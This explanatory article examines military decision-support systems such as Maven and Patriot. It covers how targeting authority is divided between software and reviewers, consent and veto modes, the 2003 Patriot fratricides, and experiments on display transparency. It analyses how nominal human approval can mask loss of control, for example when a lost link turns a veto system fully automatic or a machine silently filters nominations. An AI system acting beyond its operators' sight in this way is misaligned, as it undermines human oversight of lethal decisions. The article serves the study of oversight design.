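# Human-Machine Teaming in Military Decision Support: Interaction Design, Testing and Human Control

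## What a human-machine team is in military decision support

Armed forces collect far more images, intercepted signals and reports than their staffs can read. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Software now does much of the first sorting. A *decision support system* gathers, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. In targeting, such a system typically produces a *nomination*, which is a proposal to treat something as a target, and sends it to a person for review. Other systems draft *courses of action*, sequences of military actions that serve a commander's aim.

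Officers and engineers often use *human-machine team* to mean the software and its *operators*, the people who act on its output, change it or reject it. The term implies that design and testing should cover how people and machine affect each other, since a good machine and a good staff may still do badly together. Another concern is who is really deciding. *Human control* here means that responsible people hold the formal decision and can also understand, direct, refuse and stop what the team does, so that the outcome follows their judgment.

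### The path of one output

The US Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is unusually well documented publicly. According to CSIS, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

Suppose a drone films a vehicle at the edge of an airfield. A computer-vision model finds the vehicle in the video and puts a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The box is only a label at this stage, and the analyst is responsible for checking it. In a demonstration that DefenseScoop (2026) reported, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, needed three mouse clicks to turn something on the screen into a "detection", which then moved into a workflow. If a user selects the vehicle as a target, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, comparing time to strike,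 distance and fuel. The user picks one. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes the version that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed, in which the request then goes up the chain of command for approval. After the order, sensors watch the strike and the staff store their damage assessments in the same system.

Lawyers are missing from that demonstration, but they appear in the staff sequence that Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) takes from the journalist Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander the consequences of various strikes. Planners then turn the database into a war plan,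 and the operations staff use that plan to write orders for the flying units.

People act at nearly every step, but each works mostly from what the previous step produced. The lawyer advises on a target as the file describes it, so if the file wrongly calls a building a barracks, even sound legal advice will treat it as one. The commander chooses among the options on the screen and may never learn what the ranking left out. Some of the most consequential human work, such as keeping the no-strike list up to date, happened months or years earlier, and the person who approves the strike may be unable to tell how well it was done.

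Software greatly compresses these steps. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000. It also reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting without loss of analytical rigor. That may be true, but CSIS gives figures only for staff numbers and throughput, not for error rates.

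### Autonomous weapons and the loop

Decision support is different from an autonomous weapon, though public debate confuses the two. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes a type between these two, the operator-supervised weapon, which needs no further input but which an operator can override.

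The directive applies only to weapon systems. On a plain reading, this excludes software that only nominates targets, even if a missile is fired at one of them ten minutes later.

Most people know the same distinctions by where the human is relative to a "loop" of decision and action. With a human *in the loop*, the machine needs a person's approval before it acts, an arrangement also called *consent*. With a human *on the loop*, the machine proceeds unless a person stops it, which amounts to a *veto*. With a human *out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" with the operator-supervised one.

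These labels describe how people use a machine more than the machine itself. The defense company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, able to step in while the drone runs the whole mission. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final decision on each engagement, which puts the operator in the loop. A change of procedure could move the operator from in the loop to on the loop without a change to the drone.

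The labels also don't specify how much time may pass between a decision and the action it authorizes. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes before the launch. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and a drone finds one of them behind a barn. The directive's phrase about specific target groups does not settle whether the commander selected that tank.

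Terms such as "human in the loop" are even less useful for decision support. Every such system has a human in the loop by definition, because a person keeps the formal decision, so the label doesn't distinguish a staff that weighs each nomination from one that clicks through them.

### Why approval does not show control

Military leaders usually answer worries about AI targeting by saying that a human makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," a statement quoted at the start of *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). He may well be right, but that doesn't establish whether the person deciding could tell a good target nomination from a bad one.

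Early in the Iran war, an American Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab. Defense One put the death toll at 175, and a UN mission put it at 157. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door, and that a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One infers that Maven let targeting run faster than people could validate it. The preliminary findings support only the narrower conclusion that an outdated record passed through a process in which humans select all targets. A slower staff with the same record might have made the same mistake, or might have had time to check the record against newer imagery.

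It is still unclear how much the software contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October, when the Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry, that he believed a human made the final decision. If he is right, the case shows that having a human make the final decision guarantees little.

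Two phrases dominate official discussion of the human role. The US directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", language that Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, calls a centerpiece of the American position at the United Nations. A NATO working group preferred *meaningful human control*, which it defined in part as "the ability to make timely, informed choices to influence AI-based systems". *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the US National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming, quotes this definition. Neither phrase has an agreed meaning, and their legal force is a separate question.

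The NATO group did, however, break its phrase into conditions that someone could check. The person must be free to choose, able to affect what the system does, and have time to engage with it and alter its behavior. The person must also understand the situation well enough, and be able to predict both the system's behavior and the effects of the environment. A signature on a strike request is evidence, at most, that the person was free to choose, and it is weak evidence of that if refusing is slow or unwelcome. According to the preliminary account of Minab, the people involved could have refused the target but did not understand the situation well enough to see a reason to.

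An invented example shows how approval and control come apart when time is the problem. Imagine a review cell that receives nominations from a machine and passes or rejects each one. All of its numbers are made up:

| Feature of the invented review cell | Value |
|---|---|
| Nominations arriving | 60 an hour |
| Share that are wrong | 5%, or 3 an hour on average |
| Reviewers | 4 |
| Time for a full check | 6 minutes |
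| Wrong nominations that a full check catches | 80% |
| Right nominations that a full check rejects | 10% |
| Time for a glance | Negligible |
| Wrong nominations that a glance catches | 20% |

Each reviewer can finish ten full checks an hour, so the cell can manage 40, and 60 nominations arrive. Full checks for everything would take six reviewers, who would let through an average of 0.6 wrong nominations an hour. Four reviewers who only glanced would let through 2.4, four times as many. In both cases the log would look the same: a named person decided on every nomination. An auditor who asked only whether a human had approved each one would give both cells full marks. (Careful checking has its own price. The six reviewers would also throw out 5.7 of the 57 right nominations each hour.)

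Sixty an hour is not an extreme figure either, since the eventual goal for Maven is far higher. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports, from a CSET study, that soldiers and software together should help a commander make 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Not all of those would be decisions to strike. If 20 people divided them equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision.

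### When people and a machine count as a team

The Institute for Defense Analyses briefing *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the Pentagon's director of operational testing, sets a fairly strict standard for a team. The people and the machine must pursue the same goal, both affect the situation, and coordinate their actions. A person and a robot that search separate halves of a disaster zone share a goal and both change the situation, but they are not a team because neither adjusts to the other.

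Wojton and colleagues contrast this with a tool, which handles "inputs, not goals", needs direct instruction and completes only the functions assigned to it. By that standard, much of today's decision support is a tool. The model that draws yellow boxes processes video frames, but it shares no goal with the analyst and does not change course when she does. An algorithm that ranks strike aircraft produces a list when a user asks for one. A map that merges many feeds is a display, however good it is. A chatbot that only answers questions about the battlefield is closer to being a teammate but still waits for instructions. The machine in the invented cell is also a tool if it sends 60 nominations an hour regardless of what the reviewers do with them.

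A software agent that watches a stretch of coast would count as a teammate if it redirected a sensor when cloud came in, asked an analyst about an ambiguous ship and dropped a line of search once she had taken it over. Companies are moving toward such agents. Just Security cites the firm Scale AI, which describes agents that plan, test and carry out multistep actions as teammates of human staff. Just Security also notes that it is unclear where such agents fall in the Pentagon's weapons categories.

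Many people inside and outside the services use the word more loosely. The Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023) urged the Pentagon to widen its definition to include AI with no physical form, such as decision support software. An Air Force officer described a series of command experiments to AFCEA, a military communications association, and used "human-machine teaming" for crews who devise their own machine aids and then work together. Under the strict definition, those aids could well be tools.

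### The dispute over the word

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, would rather not call machines teammates. According to the National Academies committee, he objects that a "perfect teammate" sounds appealing but designers may be unable to deliver one, and users will end up misled and disappointed. He prefers names such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and that people remain in charge. In his essay *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he rejects the idea that autonomous machines can replace human responsibility. A military operator who thinks of the software as a colleague may assume that it has noticed what a colleague would notice, such as a playground. The operator may also feel that the software shares the blame for a mistake, even though a court-martial cannot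 try software.

The National Academies committee concedes that current AI systems "fall substantially short of the criteria for an effective teammate". It also holds that the human should be in charge, for ethical and practical reasons, and that calling a machine a teammate does not give it equal authority or responsibility. Armies have long worked with dogs and birds without giving them equal authority. The committee uses the word to draw attention to interdependence. A rifle or a map improves a soldier's performance, but it does not take over part of a task in a way that requires other team members to adjust their own work. More capable machines do, which increases the need for coordination. This matters for testing because, according to Wojton and colleagues, knowledge of the individual members is not enough to predict how the team will perform.

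Both sides leave responsibility with people. They still disagree about how the word affects designers and users, and there is little evidence on that question. The committee argues from research on human teams and from its own judgment, and Shneiderman's warning about misled users is a plausible prediction. To settle the question, researchers would have to give matched crews the same software under the two descriptions and compare how many wrong outputs they accept.

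The case for testing people and machines together does not depend on whether the machine counts as a tool or a teammate. Wojton and colleagues thought existing methods were adequate for humans using tools and reserved their new framework for true teams. Later work suggests that they left too many systems to the existing methods. Singh (2025) compared several ways of combining people with AI in a test bed that involved roadside bombs. Changing only the human's role altered the results significantly, while technical performance stayed constant. Even using a larger map with the same density of bombs greatly changed the relative performance of some arrangements. If the same holds for real staffs, a target classifier's excellent score is weak evidence of how well the cell using it will perform. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also lists human-machine teaming and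 the fit between system and user among the areas to test during development.

Several design requirements also apply whether the machine is seen as a teammate or a tool. Operators must be able to tell what the machine is doing and roughly what it will do next. They need the time and authority to refuse its output, and a way to switch it off. A named person must answer for the result. The US weapons directive already includes some of these requirements without describing machines as teammates. It requires interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

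The two views differ on how much initiative a machine should take. The committee wants teammates that back each other up, so the machine would have to act on a model of what the people know and need, sometimes before anyone asks. If the machine in the invented cell held back its least urgent nominations whenever the queue grew, a supporter of the metaphor would call that coordination. Shneiderman's followers might call it a useful setting, as long as a reviewer had chosen it and could see it working. Either way, testers would need to find out which nominations the machine holds back and whether the reviewers know.

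## Dividing tasks and authority between people and machine

If the machine in the hypothetical cell holds back nominations when the queue grows, the software is making part of the decision, even though the reviewers still pass or reject everything they see. The phrase "a person decides" is too coarse to describe this split. Designers therefore break the work into stages or subtasks and state what the machine does in each, and on whose authority.

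### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides tasks into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Writers on aviation and health care have since used this division.

A ten-level scale describes how far the decision stage is automated. At level 1 the machine gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person consents, and at level 6 it does so unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 the machine acts first and informs people afterwards, always at level 7, on request at level 8, and at its own discretion at level 9. At level 10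 it decides and acts without any human involvement.

In the review cell, the machine gathers and analyzes information with almost no human help. It scans imagery, labels objects, matches them with records and sends the reviewers 60 nominations an hour. The reviewers make the decisions, so that stage is at level 4 or 5, depending on whether the system automatically forwards a nomination once they approve it. An official who looked only at the decision stage would conclude that the cell is firmly under human control.

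But suppose the machine screens 600 objects, another invented number, to find the 60. The reviewers never see the other 540. They can remove items from the list but can't add any, and they judge the listed items largely by the labels and records the machine attached. If an engineer lowers the threshold at which the software labels a truck a missile launcher, the cell will pass different targets, even though the reviewers and the level of automation at the decision stage haven't changed.

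Shared sources of error make this worse. A full check in the cell catches 80% of wrong nominations on average. But if the reviewers check a building against the same database that the machine used, an outdated entry will cause both to make the same error. The check might then catch nearly every mislabeled truck but almost no former barracks still listed as barracks, and hiring more reviewers would barely help.

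*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared three ways of dividing targeting between pilot and computer. Twelve professional pilots performed tracking, monitoring and targeting tasks in a flight simulator. In the manual condition, they did all the targeting themselves. In the partly automated condition, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot controlled only the weapon's release. In the fully automated condition, the computer released the weapon too. Tracking error was highest in the manual condition and also differed between the two automated ones, so keeping the release decision affected how well pilots did their other work. However, tracking error doesn't measure whether a pilot would have refused to fire at a target the computer had misidentified.

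The practical lesson of the model is to write down each stage separately. Under 2022 guidance on the website of Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, designers should state which of the four functions the machine can perform for each task, and under what conditions it may do so without human oversight. A targeting cell could do the same on a single page, where the entry for analysis would probably be the most revealing.

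### Coactive design

A list of stages shows who does what, but not what each party needs from the other to do it. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) object that methods based on dividing up tasks tend to ignore coordination. They start instead from *interdependence*, the relationships that parties rely on to manage what each lacks or could do better with help.

A dependence is *hard* if the joint work can't proceed without help and *soft* if help only makes the work faster or more reliable. A remedy for one dependence often creates another. For example, a blind person who depends on a guide dog to navigate then needs a way to control where the dog goes.

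Some dependencies of this kind stay hidden until something fails. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes an earlier fault in the Patriot air defense system: its computer tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time without a reboot. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they didn't hurry to install it because they doubted that operators would leave the computer running that long. Accurate tracking therefore depended on how often crews rebooted the computer, which the developers had misjudged.

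Coactive design is meant to bring such things out early. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Designers list the subtasks and what each requires in knowledge, skill, sensing or authority.
2. They write down the possible arrangements, with one party performing the subtask and others supporting.
3. They rate the performer: able to do it, able but unreliable, able to contribute but not enough, or unable. They rate each supporter by whether its help would be impossible, required, good for reliability or good for speed.
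4. They read along the rows for dependencies, such as a gap that someone else can fill or an unreliable step that someone else can back up.
5. They decide which of these relationships to support, and derive requirements from them.

The requirements are of three kinds and apply to the people as well as to the machine. A party is *observable* if others can see the relevant parts of its status and knowledge, *predictable* if others can rely on its future actions when planning their own, and *directable* if others can change its behavior. Johnson and colleagues advise against maximizing these qualities, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

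Their example is a robot that can avoid obstacles but can't reliably tell whether it could drive over one. A person could help if they can see the obstacle (observability), their answer changes the robot's route (directability), and the robot always asks before driving on (predictability). An image with a yes-or-no question meets all three requirements. In the original system, the robot proceeded autonomously if the answer came too late, which is a sensible default for driving among rocks but a poor one for a targeting cell.

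Applied to the review cell, the method might give the following table. The ratings and thresholds are as invented as the cell.

| Subtask | Machine | Reviewer | Dependence | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the object | Able but unreliable | Can improve reliability | Soft: the reviewer needs the original evidence | *Observable:* from any nomination, a reviewer can open the source image, with its time and place, within 5 seconds |
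| Confirm that the record is current | Contributes: can compare dates, but can't tell whether a building has changed use | Able, given new imagery or an answer from the record's owner | Hard: the machine needs the reviewer's finding, and the reviewer needs the record's history | *Observable and predictable:* each nomination shows when a person last verified the record; testers insert 20 records past the age limit, and the machine holds all 20 until a reviewer clears them |
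| Compare with the no-strike list | Able, if the list is complete | Can add places and settle doubtful matches | Hard: the machine needs the additions | *Directable:* within 1 minute of a reviewer's adding a place, the machine blocks all nominations there |
| Order the queue | Able | Can correct priorities | Soft: reviewers need to know what is waiting and why | *Predictable:* for 20 pairs of nominations, trained reviewers correctly foresee which will come first in at least 18 |
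| Pass or reject | No authority | Able but unreliable | Hard: the machine needs a decision, and the reviewer needs a usable way to refuse | *Directable:* rejecting takes no more steps than passing, and a rejected object comes back only with new evidence |
| Recall a nomination after passing it | Can transmit the recall | Able to decide on it | Hard: the reviewer needs the machine to reach the planners | *Directable and observable:* a recall reaches the planners within 30 seconds, and the reviewer sees that it arrived |

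The second row took the most thought because a record has several dates: when someone photographed the place, when someone last edited the file, and when someone last verified that the building is what the file calls it. Only the third matters, and it is the easiest to lose. If a clerk reformats an old entry, the file looks recent even if nobody has checked the building for ten years. A requirement to show "the date of the record" would allow the display to show the date of that edit.

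The row also creates a new dependence, as the guide dog does. Once the machine holds old records, somebody has to clear them, and the record's owner may work in another command and be asleep. If held nominations pile up, the cell will be tempted to raise the age limit, so the specification also has to name who may change it and require a log of every change.

Johnson and colleagues call this last step evaluation of change. They learned its value while building a system for a virtual contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The team recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. This failed repeatedly, because the robot could not verify its own grasp and the script had removed the operator's chance to do so. The team then let operators step through the script and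 see each coming action, but any failure still meant starting again. The version that worked also let operators change, repeat or skip a step.

In the five hose runs of the contest, operators paused the scripts nine times a run on average to check on them and made seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, and the team recovered from all eight. It won the contest with 52 points against 39 for the runner-up, in a field of 26 teams. The result is encouraging, but the method's inventors were also the contestants, and they may have won because they were skilled engineers with a good walking algorithm. Nobody gave a second team the same robot software and a different design method. The account of the hose script is better evidence than the ranking because it shows which missing relationship caused the failure and which change fixed it.

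### Consent, veto and delegation

The table assigns reviewers the authority to pass or reject, but does not specify the terms of that authority. Those terms may be consent, veto or *delegation within preset limits*, in which a person authorizes a class of actions in advance and the machine carries them out without announcing each one.

MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, on automation in aviation, describes consent as a mode in which the system decides and acts and the human concurs. This may surprise people who regard consent as the safe option. The paper reserves "the human decides" for modes in which the machine only suggests. The distinction matters because, under consent, the system has already framed the choice that the human approves.

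Each arrangement needs a specification. For the review cell, where "proceed" means only that a nomination goes on to the strike planners, it might look like this:

| To specify | Consent | Veto | Delegation within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | Any qualified reviewer, for one nomination | The cell's supervisor, for a named class of nominations | The commander, in a written order |
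| Bounds | This object, on the evidence that the reviewer saw | Only classes in which reviewers can examine every item before the veto period ends | Area, type of object, maximum number, and the data quality below which the machine must stop |
| Expiry | After 10 minutes, or sooner if the object moves | At the end of the shift | After a set time or number of actions, whichever comes first |
| How to stop it | Withhold or withdraw approval | Veto the item, or return the whole class to consent | Cancel the order with one control, which also lists what is already under way |
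| If the link drops | Nothing new proceeds, and unused approvals expire | The veto clock stops until the link returns | The machine starts nothing new and treats work in progress as the order prescribes |

The last line matters most for veto. Silence blocks an action under consent but permits it under veto. If all four reviewers left the room for an hour, a consent system would send on nothing, while a veto system would send on all 60 nominations, including the three wrong ones. A broken link, a crashed screen or a distracted supervisor has the same effect. Unless the machine regularly confirms that a person is present and connected, a lost link makes a veto system fully automatic, possibly without anyone noticing. A simple test is to cut the cable halfway through the veto period and see what the machine sends.

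Delegation has a different weakness, which is that the person decides early, when the situation is still partly unknown. The order therefore needs well-chosen limits. An expiry time requires someone to review the order, and it should be short where the situation changes quickly. The commander who sent drones after a particular tank formation 20 minutes earlier would have needed an expiry time measured in minutes.

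The first line of the table can also affect how people perform. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* discusses systems in which automation switches on and off during the work. The person or the computer may control the switch, or each may propose changes for the other to approve. Earlier studies had found that this choice affects task performance, awareness of the situation and workload, regardless of which stage the machine takes over. If the review cell's machine can switch itself from consent to veto when the queue gets long, it will do so when the reviewers are least able to notice.

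Consent is not the right choice everywhere. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defense, is no enthusiast for automation, but in *Patriot Wars* he accepts that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for people to take part in directly. For a crew under missile attack, doing nothing by default can also get people killed. The review cell rarely faces such urgency, since a building will usually still be there in an hour.

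### When people have to take over

In every table row on lost links or withdrawn authority, people end up doing the work themselves. This fallback is safe only if they are still able to do that work, but designers often treat it as a safe state.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024), describes the crash of Air France Flight 447. In June 2009, ice on parts of the aircraft caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off over the Atlantic. The crew's responses then stalled the plane. The pilots received so many alerts that they had great difficulty recognizing what was happening, even though one was a stall warning. Automation had also made such emergencies rare, and critics feared that pilots were losing the skills to handle them. The accident is consistent with that fear but doesn't show how much skill loss contributed, because poor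 displays would have caused much the same confusion.

Hawley reports that after Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the general in charge of Army air defense training at Fort Bliss asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment, given "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Watching a system that is nearly always right doesn't prepare a crew for that minute.

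If the machine fails, people in the review cell also have to do a different kind of work. They usually judge nominations, but they would then have to search raw imagery for objects, a skill they may never have learned. There would also be too few of them. In exercises that CSET described, about 20 people using software matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000, but they can't do that much work when the software stops. Such a staff would have to fall back on a much shorter list of targets. Commanders have to agree to that before the failure, or they will press the cell to keep up the old rate by guesswork.

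A fallback requirement can specify that the machine must hand over a list of what it was doing, what it had finished and which data it no longer treated as reliable. It can also require the cell to work a shift without the machine regularly, for example every month, while supervisors record how many objects the reviewers find and how many they get wrong. Testers should also switch the machine off without warning, because people can reread the manual before a scheduled exercise.

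Manual controls can be essential even when they are rarely used, so usage statistics alone can be a poor basis for removing them. In the DARPA contest, operators gave 99% of the robot's arm commands through a convenient on-screen model and the other 1% by moving individual joints. Johnson and colleagues report that without the joint commands they would have failed three of the five hose runs.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

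The Patriot's wartime history shows how these choices combine. Its radar detects and tracks objects, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it. The two modes differ only at the decision stage, after the software has classified the object.

According to Hawley, the automatic mode descended from Safeguard, an earlier system for defending against a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode. Then Patriot engaged Iraqi Scud missiles automatically in the 1991 Gulf War, which left the Army confident. Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

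The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003 (GMT), killing both airmen, as it descended toward its base in Kuwait. A symbol on the crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

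The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile using very broad criteria that covered such missiles from all over the world. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Patriot crews had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practiced on generic threats more than on false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

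The crew also had little other information to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery and lacked the wider air picture. They hadn't loaded the codes for one of the identification modes that every coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder for the encrypted mode had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit may not have displayed it. In coactive design terms, observability failed on both sides, because the airmen couldn't tell that their aircraft wasn't answering the identification query and the soldiers couldn't see the air traffic around them.

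US Central Command's investigation, summarized in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The crew had the authority to decide whether to fire, and they killed two allies while following their instructions. They had a minute, which was enough time to fire or hold fire, but almost all their evidence came from the system they were supposed to check.

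Commanders then tried to add a second check before firing. Hawley reports that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April the radars produced a false ballistic missile track, which he attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered launchers to ready. He meant for the crews to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The launch destroyed a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

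Accounts of the second case conflict over the soldiers' conduct. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the military investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details of them. A press account in the AI Incident Database says that a battery mistook the jet for a missile and that a coordination center then wrongly designated its path as a missile track. Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and that the reprimand a board recommended for the tactical director was unwarranted. Hawley and the investigation could both be right if the crews broke a written procedure that their training hadn't made habitual. In either case, the standby order was a poor substitute for consent because it gave the command "ready" two meanings, and which one applied depended on a mode that someone had set elsewhere.

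The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed both shootdowns together and found that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were a poor match for the conditions. Its largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the crews faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. A system that misclassified one friendly sortie in 4,500 would have produced about as many false missiles as there were real ones. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training. It also credited the system with stopping at least eight of the nine missiles, and probably all nine, so simply banning automation would have weakened the defense against missiles.

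### The other practice, on Aegis ships

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job at sea, and Kahn and colleagues compare the two services to show how much organizations matter. Aegis can also identify objects and fire on its own. But the Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify each radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the ship is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy manual warns that identification equipment may be faulty and tells crews to get more aircraft to look at the contact, but to assume it is an enemy if time is short.

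Aegis also seems to make it easier to delegate only some tasks. Crews can switch on separate rules, called doctrines, for querying aircraft, assigning identities, removing clutter from the display, alerting people to threats, or firing within set parameters, and some of these apply only in a chosen area. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode," with few points where operators can influence it. Kahn and colleagues treat the two machines as very similar and attribute the contrast to training and doctrine. If Hawley is right, the software explains part of the contrast, and retraining the Army's crews would not have been enough.

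The Navy's practice didn't prevent disaster either. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. This was the opposite of the Patriot crews' error in 2003, when they accepted a wrong classification, which is usually attributed to automation bias. More human involvement did no good in the Persian Gulf, although it would have helped in Kuwait.

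The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show which approach is better. The manual that documents the Navy's skepticism appeared three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what the *Vincennes* crew had learned, and the Navy may have written some of it in response. *Machine Failing* traces both accidents instead to flaws in how the services acquired and developed the software. The two systems also had different missions, and the public record consists largely of engagements that went wrong. To compare the practices fairly, researchers would need to count the friendly aircraft that each service's crews recognized in time, and how often the first sign of doubt came from the person or from the machine.

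## What the machine must show its operators

The symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated that a missile was coming, and the crew had little to check that conclusion against. Designers of decision support must decide what else to show, and how to add it without making the conclusion hard to find.

### What, why and what next

Much of the research since 2014 follows a scheme from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, call an interface *transparent* if it helps an operator understand a system's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. They sort the information into three levels:

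1. What the system is doing: its current state, its goal and the action it proposes.
2. Why: its reasoning, and the constraints that it took into account.
3. What it predicts: the likely consequences, the chance of success, and the uncertainty in those forecasts.

The display levels come from Mica Endsley's theory of human awareness, in which people first perceive the elements of a situation, then grasp what they mean together, then project what will happen. The display levels don't have to build on one another as these steps do. An operator in a hurry may do well enough with the proposed action and the forecast, and read the reasons later.

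Chen and colleagues don't expect trust to rise with transparency. If a display reveals that the system is unreliable, operators should trust it less. Success means that operators accept right advice and overrule wrong advice more often. The model also covers a case that simple scoring misses, in which the operator sees that the advice is wrong but replaces it with another wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues expected more information to increase the operator's workload, because there is more to read. The software can offset some of this by doing calculations that the operator would otherwise do in their head.

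### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

In an early test, operators' performance and trust rose with a software agent's transparency, without an increase in workload or response time. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles while the agent recommended a main plan and a backup for every mission. Each person completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

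Results for uncertainty were more mixed. In a related evaluation, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), usability seemed to fall once the display showed uncertainty, even as performance rose. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that adding uncertainty didn't raise trust any further, which isn't a failure by the model's own logic.

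People can improve by accepting more right advice, rejecting more wrong advice, or both, and a single performance score does not distinguish between these. Later Australian experiments measured the two separately. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing the better of two unmanned vehicles by travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, students saw only how the adviser weighted the three criteria. For the other half, they also saw bar charts of each calculated score and the conditions, such as rain, used to calculate it.

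With the fuller display, students accepted right advice more often, decided faster and reported less workload, but were no better at rejecting wrong advice. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with this kind of task and found the same pattern. The fuller display also made people more inclined to agree with the adviser in general.

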